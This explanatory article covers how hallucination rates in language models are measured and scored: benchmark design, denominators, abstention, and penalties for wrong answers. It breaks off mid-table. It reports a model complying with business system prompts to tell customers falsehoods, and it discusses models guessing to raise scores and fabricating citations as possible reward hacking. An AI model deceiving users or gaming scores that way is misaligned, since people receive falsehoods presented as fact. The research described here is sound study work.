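# Measuring hallucination rates in language models and weighing reliability against style

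## What a hallucination rate is

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. A hallucination rate measures how often this happens as a share of some total, such as the questions in a test or the separate claims in a long answer. AI companies publish these rates when they release a model, and independent firms use them to rank models.

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. It produces sentences by repeating that prediction, and further training turns it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Predicting the next word doesn't involve checking facts. Spelling and grammar follow regular patterns, so a model rarely gets them wrong, but no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model can easily give a plausible but wrong date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*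 (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and three wrong dates for his birthday.

Published definitions are often shorter than the one above. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. Either definition works for a test of short factual questions. Both work less well for documents, where a true sentence can still be a fault, and for fiction, where a false sentence usually isn't one.

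### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

Suppose a tourist leaflet misprints the opening year of the Eiffel Tower as 1899 instead of 1889. A user pastes the leaflet into a chatbot and asks for a summary. If the summary gives the year as 1889, that date is correct but nothing in the leaflet supports it, whereas 1899 would be faithful to the leaflet but false.

Which of the two counts as a hallucination depends on the task. A summary of a contract or a medical record should report what the document contains, so a silent correction is a fault even when it is right. The best summary of the leaflet would give 1899 and add that the year looks like a misprint. But someone who asks when the Eiffel Tower opened wants the real year, even if a leaflet has it wrong.

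Researchers have built separate tests for recalling facts and for staying faithful to a text. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without documents or web search, and its answers are checked against facts about the world. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In a grounded test, the model must stay faithful to a document supplied with the question. Vectara, a company that runs a public hallucination leaderboard, has each model summarize articles from a private collection. A model that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the other, because they require different skills.

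Both tests are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so different models are tested in the same way. Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so test makers often use a grader model, which is a second language model or a smaller program trained for grading. It labels each answer by comparing it with the reference answer or the document. Graders also make mistakes, which add some error to the published rate.

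### Jokes, fiction and role play

A false sentence counts as a hallucination only if the chatbot asserts it, meaning that it offers the sentence to the user as true of the real world. If a user asks for a limerick about the mayor of Mars, every line will be false, but the limerick misleads nobody because neither the user nor the chatbot presents the lines as fact. The same applies to a short story, or to a role play in which the chatbot plays a pirate who sailed with Blackbeard, as long as the user knows it is fiction.

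But a user may break off the role-play to ask whether Blackbeard really died in battle. From then on, a wrong answer is a hallucination, even if the model gives it in a pirate's voice.

Invented quotations are harder to classify. In a light-hearted chat about getting out of bed, for example, a chatbot might credit Mark Twain with a witty line he never wrote. The tone is playful, but the credit is a claim about a real person, and the user has no sign that it is part of the joke. If the user had asked for a fake Twain quotation, the same line would be fiction. Without such a request, it makes more sense to count it as a hallucination, since the user may repeat it as a real quotation, though careful graders could still disagree.

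Such inventions do get published. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions two cases from 2026. The New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, and a reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI tool had hallucinated.

The distinction is also unclear when a third party sets up the pretence. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a business gives to a chatbot, and customers usually don't see it. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that call for false claims, in cases where the likely harm is low. The business knows about the pretence, but the customer doesn't. Under the definition above, this is a hallucination because the customer receives a falsehood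 presented as fact. One could equally call it deception and keep "hallucination" for errors. A test that asks factual questions without such instructions will miss this behaviour.

### Four choices behind every rate

Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate chooses which questions to ask, what to count as false, which total to divide by, and whether the model may search the web or decline to answer. Changing any of these choices can substantially change the rate for the same model.

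Harder questions produce higher hallucination rates. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use. The test is a sensible way to look for progress on difficult cases, but it can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT normally errs. AA-Omniscience also became harder in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs it, removed questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower afterwards, although the models themselves had not become worse.

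The same system card also shows how much a hallucination rate depends on what counts as false. OpenAI scores each of those conversations on whether the new answer contains any error and on whether it repeats the particular error the user reported. An answer that repeats the reported error also contains an error, so the first rate is always at least as high as the second.

The choice of which total to divide by probably causes the most confusion. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and had a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of 67. It therefore got about 12% of all questions wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the remaining 9% or so. Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the wrong answers by the questions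 that the model failed to answer correctly, rather than by all questions. Here that is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

So the same set of answers yields rates of 12% and 57%, and both are correct. The 12% is how often someone asking the model such questions will get a wrong answer. The 57% is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, instead of declining or answering only in part. A model that knows very little can do very well on this second measure. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%, because when it lacks the right answer it nearly always declines or answers only in part.

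A hallucination rate also depends on what the model may do besides answer from memory, such as search the web. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from HalluHard, a test made up of short conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, hallucinated in around 60% of cases without web search and in about 30% with it.

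A response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know", is an abstention. Horokh and Rizzo point out that a model which gave that reply to everything would never hallucinate, and of course nobody would want it. Real models fall somewhere in between, and they differ more than one might expect. OpenAI compared two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
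|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers but was wrong almost three times as often. Many tests count only correct answers, so a model can raise its score by guessing but not by abstaining.

Published rates often omit these details. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* listed a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The page does not explain what the questions were or what the denominator was. It also describes a test of false statements about the model's own abilities, in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make such statements. Since 12.2 is roughly three times 4.2, the internal benchmark may be that same test, though OpenAI doesn't connect the two. If it is, the figure has little bearing on questions about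 history or medicine. The Next Web (2026) reported the result as a fall in Astra's "hallucination rate", although a model's rate depends on the test.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the launch page that Astra's listed rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back in little more than a day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That is true, but a few percentage points is as large as Astra's rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers she interviewed, noted that the system card does not give the number of test items. Without it, an outsider can't tell how many answers account for the gap between 2% and 4.2%.

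There is no basis for comparing Astra's rate of 4.2% with the 4% rate of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience. Astra's figure comes from a benchmark that OpenAI has barely described, while AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test whose rate is calculated by dividing by non-correct answers only.

### Who uses the rates

Developers use hallucination rates to find out whether a change to a model helped. To do this, they need to run the same test on each version, score it the same way, and see which kinds of question the model gets wrong. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists Vectara's grader for roughly these purposes: locating failures and measuring whether a fix worked. Developers also have a commercial interest in the result. Forlini notes that a place at the top of a leaderboard can win customers and help a company hire engineers. This is a good reason to check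 carefully any rate that a company has calculated for its own model.

Buyers, such as a law firm or a hospital choosing a model, need a test that resembles their own work, and they need to know what total the percentage is calculated from. For a firm that wants summaries of contracts, a grounded test is the closer match. Buyers also have to judge how much harm a mistake would do them, because no benchmark includes that information. A rate normally counts every error equally, but Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a wrong birthday, which may be harmless in casual use but could be harmful in a hospital that relies on it to verify a patient's treatment.

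Most ordinary users can't run tests, and they can't tell from an average over thousands of questions whether a particular answer is right. They need to know what to check. A low overall rate can even hurt them because, as Axios observes, people who trust a system more are less likely to catch its mistakes. A student about to quote somebody in an essay would benefit more from knowing how often a chatbot invents quotations than from any overall figure.

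## Asking short factual questions and counting the wrong answers

The simplest hallucination test is a closed-book quiz. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number, and the grader compares the model's reply with an answer key, which leaves little room for dispute. Longer answers are harder to grade because a single paragraph can contain a dozen claims, and only some may be true.

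OpenAI built two early tests of this kind. SimpleQA, from 2024, has 4,326 factual questions, and its grader labels each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a SimpleQA question about the years in which the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. PersonQA, which appears in several of OpenAI's system cards, consists of questions on publicly available facts about people.

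AA-Omniscience, which came out in November 2025, is larger than SimpleQA and avoids trivia. Jackson and colleagues wanted to test knowledge that people use at work, so the benchmark's 6,000 questions come from business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Together these fields account for 44% of US wages.

### Writing the questions

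Writing thousands of expert questions by hand would take a long time, so Jackson and colleagues gave most of the work to an automated agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent drafts questions about facts in authoritative sources, such as official software documentation. It then revises the drafts and discards the ones it can't repair. People only review and validate the remaining questions.

A question is kept only if it is so hard that only an expert would know the answer, has exactly one correct answer, makes sense without the source at hand, and can be answered with a short, exact reply.

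Many draft questions fail at first. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a case that the Privy Council, a British court of appeal, decided in 2020. Another draft asked about the error "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone with that page of the documentation open. The revised question names the JavaScript operation that causes the error. The agent dropped a question about the exact date the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, since someone can know Python very well without knowing that.

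To check the difficulty, the researchers also tested the questions on models from many leading labs and used the results to choose the final set. This is normal practice, but it has a large effect on the rates.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in the method. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their wording may suit GPT-5 and related models better than other companies' models. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so a law firm in Lisbon would learn little from the law score about how well a model knows Portuguese law.

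Only 600 of the questions are public. The rest are private because a model trained on them could get a high score by memorizing the answers. The public sample is large enough to estimate a model's overall score, but too small to give reliable results for a single field.

### Asking and marking

Each question comes with a short instruction that names the topic and tells the model to give only the answer. The instruction also tells the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools, because that is better than a wrong answer.

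Jackson and colleagues summarize this as telling the model to answer only if it is confident. But the instruction doesn't include how confident the model should be or that a wrong answer loses a point. A model that is 40% sure of a date could reasonably answer or decline. Models differ a lot in how often they answer. Of the 36 models in the first round, one attempted only 42% of the questions, while every other model attempted at least 65%.

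A grader model then gives each reply one of four labels. One question requires the heat content of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but less precise than required. "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain of the value without checking a table, the grader labels the reply "not attempted".

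The grader also has instructions for borderline cases. It should accept a misspelled name if the person is clearly the same, but a software version number must match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong when the key has "1.5.0". In one example, the question is which philosopher first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and the model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. A guess therefore isn't penalized if it comes with an admission of not knowing the answer, which fits the definition of a hallucination as a falsehood presented as fact.

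Some of the grading instructions are hard to reconcile. If the answer key gives a company's earnings as "100 million", "100.2 million" counts as correct, but if the key gives a profit of 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partially correct because it has more detail than the key. Cases like these probably affect few questions, but two graders could easily disagree about them.

At launch, the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grader from a later Google model to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It made similar changes to two other tests at the same time, and most models moved by less than a point on its overall ranking.

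### Turning four counts into a score

Jackson and colleagues write *c* for the number of correct answers a model gives, *p* for partially correct ones, *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for abstentions. The four counts add up to the number of questions.

These counts can be used to calculate at least four measures. The table shows them for two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. An earlier comparison by OpenAI gave slightly different numbers. SimpleQA has no label for partial answers, so *p* is zero.

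| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Errors among attempts | i / (c + p + i) | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | −4.8 | −56.2 |

GPT-5-mini did not correctly answer 84.0% of the questions, including 20.8% that it answered wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 20.8 divided by 84.0, or 24.8%. The rate of errors among attempts excludes questions that the model declined. GPT-5-mini attempted only 36.8% of all the questions, so its rate of errors among attempts is 20.8 divided by 36.8, or 56.5%. The net score can range from −100 to 100.

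AA-Omniscience reports accuracy, the hallucination rate and the net score. In their announcement, Jackson and colleagues describe the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, leaving out partial answers. Their paper and the current leaderboard include partial answers in the denominator. Under this second definition, a vague answer that the grader accepts as partially correct lowers a model's hallucination rate just as an abstention does.

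Compared with GPT-5-mini, o4-mini gave about 200 more correct answers and about 2,400 more wrong ones, or about twelve extra errors for each extra correct answer. A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would still rank it higher.

### What each measure leaves out

Accuracy rewards guessing, and it can also underestimate how much a cautious model knows. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It attempted about another 62% of the questions, and its share of correct answers rose by less than 6 percentage points. Roughly nine in ten of the additional attempts failed, so for most users GPT-5-mini was right to decline those questions.

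The hallucination rate has the opposite problem, because it ignores how many questions a model answers correctly. This makes a tiny model such as LFM3-1.7B look better than it is, and a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because the rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly. If it had got that one right as well, its rate would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

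Real models can come close to this. Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA on four larger models and published their accuracy and net scores. The other columns in this table are calculated from those scores. The figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% | 43 |
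| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% | 7 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the worst hallucination rate of the four models, although it gave by far the most correct answers and no more wrong ones than Claude Opus 4.5. Someone choosing by hallucination rate alone would pick Opus and get about as many wrong answers but only half as many correct ones. The researchers warn that the comparison wasn't controlled, since they used each model's default settings, but the arithmetic would be the same if it were.

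The hallucination rate is still useful because it measures what a model does when it doesn't have the answer. Opus declined about half the time, and Gemini almost never did. Opus would probably be the safer choice for a company that expects its staff to ask mostly about things neither model could know, such as details of the company's own clients. Gemini would be better for questions like those in SimpleQA.

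Errors among attempts comes closest to measuring what a user wants to know about an answer, which is how likely it is to be wrong. More than half of the answers that GPT-5-mini gave on SimpleQA were wrong, though its hallucination rate was only 24.8%. But errors among attempts doesn't account for how many questions a model attempts, so a model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 4,325 would have an error rate of zero.

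For ranking models by a single number, the net score is the best of the four because it reflects both knowledge and errors. But with this score, one wrong answer cancels out one right answer, which doesn't suit uses such as drug dosing, where a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

A net score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model can get it by answering half the questions right and half wrong, or by declining them all. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always declined would have come fourth. It would also have beaten GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA. No model in the round always declined, so the problem is mostly theoretical, but it means that a model with a negative net score isn't necessarily less useful than one that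 declines every question.

Combining the measures doesn't fully remove the problem. In Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 of the 100 points, and 100% minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that always declined to answer would therefore get 5 of those 15 points. GPT-5 at its high setting would get slightly less than 5 under these weights, based on its 39% accuracy and 81% hallucination rate when AA-Omniscience launched.

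Readers of a leaderboard can avoid most of these traps by calculating the share of all questions that a model got wrong, which is 100% minus the accuracy, multiplied by the hallucination rate. At launch, GPT-5 failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of those, so it got about 49% of the whole test wrong. Grok 4 had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64%, so it got about 39% wrong.

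The same calculation is a useful check on models with low hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate in the Jackson and colleagues paper was 26%, among the lowest in the first round. But it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions. It therefore gave more wrong answers than right ones, for a net score of about −6. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models of this type may work well with search tools, because a model that can identify gaps in its knowledge can search for the missing facts. That seems plausible, but a closed-book test can't show whether it's true.

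These figures are all averages over very different subjects. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A hospital or law firm should look at the score for its own field before the overall one.

Among the models whose developers publish their size, larger ones tended to answer more questions correctly, but Jackson and colleagues found that they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Knowing more facts and recognizing the limits of one's knowledge seem to be partly separate abilities, and training can improve either one.

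### Why hard questions don't predict everyday errors

A test stops being useful for ranking models once the best ones can answer nearly every question, so test makers look for hard questions and replace those that have become easy. When Artificial Analysis did this to AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it also removed the 600 public questions, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. The new version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics, and the firm warns against comparing its scores directly with those from the first version. The firm also renamed the Omniscience Index the Net Score.

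Version 1.1 has a new public sample of questions that developers can use to test their own models. Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 (1 would be perfect). A developer who runs only the public questions should therefore get a good estimate of the overall net score.

Removing easy questions changes some measures much more than others. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions, answers 900 correctly and 40 wrongly, and declines 60. The test maker then removes 800 of the questions that the model answered correctly, because they were too easy. The model hasn't changed, and its 40 errors are the same 40 errors:

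| Measure | All 1,000 questions | The 200 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 4% | 20% |
| Errors among attempts | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| Net score | 86 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 40% |

The share of wrong answers is now five times as high, and the error rate among attempted questions is almost seven times as high. The hallucination rate stays at 40% because it excludes correct answers.

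This makes the hallucination rate look more stable than it is. A real filter uses the results of many models, so it also removes some questions that this model got wrong or declined, which can raise or lower its rate. The rate also depends on what kinds of questions remain. A model may readily decline a question about a person it has no information about, but guess at the version number of a program it has a lot of information about. A test with more questions of the second kind would give it a higher rate.

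Neither AA-Omniscience nor SimpleQA therefore measures how often a chatbot will be wrong in ordinary use. In their announcement, Jackson and colleagues reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly "when given a difficult question". Without that qualifier, the claim would almost certainly be false, because most people rarely ask about subjects like Privy Council cases. The researchers also caution in their paper that a model's apparent reliability on their questions may not hold for easier or harder ones.

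Claude Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of about 57% on version 1.1. If a user asks mostly easy questions and the model can answer 98% of them correctly, it would be wrong about 1.1% of the time, assuming it guesses on the remaining 2% as often as it does in the test. For a user with harder questions, of which the model can answer only 80%, the same rate would give errors on about 11%.

The 98% and the 80% are invented, and no leaderboard can supply the real number because it depends on what the user asks. A company could estimate it by collecting a few hundred questions its staff have asked and having someone who knows the subject mark the model's answers. If staff will be using the model with web search, the trial should include web search too.

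## How scoring rules reward or discourage guessing

On SimpleQA, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy even though it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, think this kind of scoring helps explain why chatbots still hallucinate. They make two separate arguments in a paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. The first is a mathematical result about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. The second concerns the tests that developers use afterwards, most of which give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer.

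### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model will usually produce some errors even if its training text contains none. Repeating falsehoods from the training text therefore explains only some of the errors models make.

The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. The sorting test is an equal mix of valid statements from the training text and false statements picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. The theorem then says:

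error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. V/E is usually tiny. A person's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

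The factor of 2 comes from how the sorting test is built. If the model accepts a false statement, it must produce that statement with a probability above 1/E. The same statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the sorting test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the sorting errors. The model can also reject valid statements by giving each a low probability. But a calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as the training text does, and if few of these are valid, most must be false.

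Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date falls just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the sorting test, so the sorting error rate is one half. Doubling that and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum error rate of 99.7%, since δ is zero when no date is above the cut-off. The model's real error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

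Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model will be missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so this result sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

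The minimum is approximate, which matters for small collections of text. The full theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts 2/E, δ and a sample-size term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a well-calibrated model, the 20% minimum falls only to about 19% with a billion examples, but to about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the share of facts seen once, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

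### What the theorem leaves open

The birthday result assumes that facts are random and unrelated, that each can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the last two assumptions fail. But many real facts can be partly guessed. For example, a surname is some evidence of where a person was born.

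Facts seen only once in the training data can't explain every hallucination. Books and research papers are usually mentioned several times, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, yet invented references have been a well-known problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain letter-counting mistakes similarly, since models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

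The theorem sets a useful minimum only for well-calibrated models, as models tend to be straight after pretraining. A model that avoids errors by always declining doesn't contradict the theorem, because its δ is close to 1. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the same research describes a less extreme case, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines everything else. Later training can move a chatbot in this direction by making it decline to answer more often than people do in its training text. So the theorem doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable, and it can't be used to predict the hallucination rate of a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude.

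### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong marking

If later training can teach a model to decline, scoring rules may help explain why models still guess. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining, and has a higher one whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

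When a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, guessing raises the expected score however little the model knows. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, as OpenAI notes, and a random choice among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because the model still gains by guessing whenever a search finds nothing.

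To see how common this marking is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four popular leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". Among them were GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, in which models repair software; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects. The exception, WildBench, uses a grader model to score replies to real user chats out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could still score lower than a hallucination.

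The review is small, and part of it is out of date because one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some of the ten tests also have little to do with hallucination. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas. But the habit of looking only at accuracy extends to tests that were meant to work differently. According to *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, an ideal model would skip the questions it isn't confident about. Companies still often quote only a model's accuracy on SimpleQA.

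It is harder to show that this scoring causes models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize for test scores when they choose data, methods and models. That is plausible, but they don't measure it. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, supports changing the benchmarks but acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved abstention without any such change. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers can evidently resist the incentive, at least on some tests.

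Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined whether incentives contribute to invented references. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but reduced it in the three versions that had only been pretrained.

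We would expect this if training rewards answers for looking well sourced. However, Naboulsi predicted the steepest rise on questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and that didn't happen. The trained versions may also simply be better at following instructions, including requests for citations they don't have. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

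### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to deduct L points for a wrong answer while still scoring an abstention 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which Kalai and colleagues call the correctness threshold, t.

| Penalty L | Threshold t = L/(1 + L) | When a guess pays |
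|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always |
| 1 | 0.5 | More than 50% likely to be right |
| 3 | 0.75 | More than 75% likely to be right |
| 9 | 0.9 | More than 90% likely to be right |

A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. (OpenAI's preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that is a slip. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of about 67%.)

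Exams for people have penalized wrong answers for decades, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Anthropic used the net score, which has a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, in a 2026 evaluation.

The penalty for a wrong answer sets how confident a model must be for answering to improve its expected score. Choosing that penalty is a value judgement about how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry. With a penalty of 1, a model that is 51% sure would maximize its expected score by answering in both cases.

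The size of the penalty for a wrong answer can also change which model ranks first. Ravikumar rescored the published SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024. With a penalty of 1, OpenAI's o1-preview was first and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had declined three-quarters of the questions, was fourth. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet was first and o1-preview was fifth. All eight models scored below zero under both penalties, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that readers can use the one that matches how harmful wrong answers are for them. This seems better than asking everyone to agree on one penalty.

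### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran the kind of experiment that Naboulsi asks for, but with mathematics problems instead of citations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a fixed penalty. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for each penalty value.

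| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by only about one percentage point. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell by three-quarters, but correct answers fell by more than a quarter. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 led the model to decline every puzzle.

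This is probably the best evidence that scoring affects guessing, because the penalty was almost the only difference between the copies. It doesn't show how much of the hallucination in commercial chatbots comes from benchmarks, because a leaderboard affects a model only through its developers' decisions, while a training reward changes the model directly.

### Putting the rule in the question

Most tests that penalize errors apply the penalty during grading and don't state it in the prompt. A model that tends to guess therefore does well on an accuracy test and badly on one with a penalty, while a cautious model does the opposite. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

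An experiment on SimpleQA with four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) tested whether the scores would lead a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers the question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

The table shows the average score per question, without the check and then with it.

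| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

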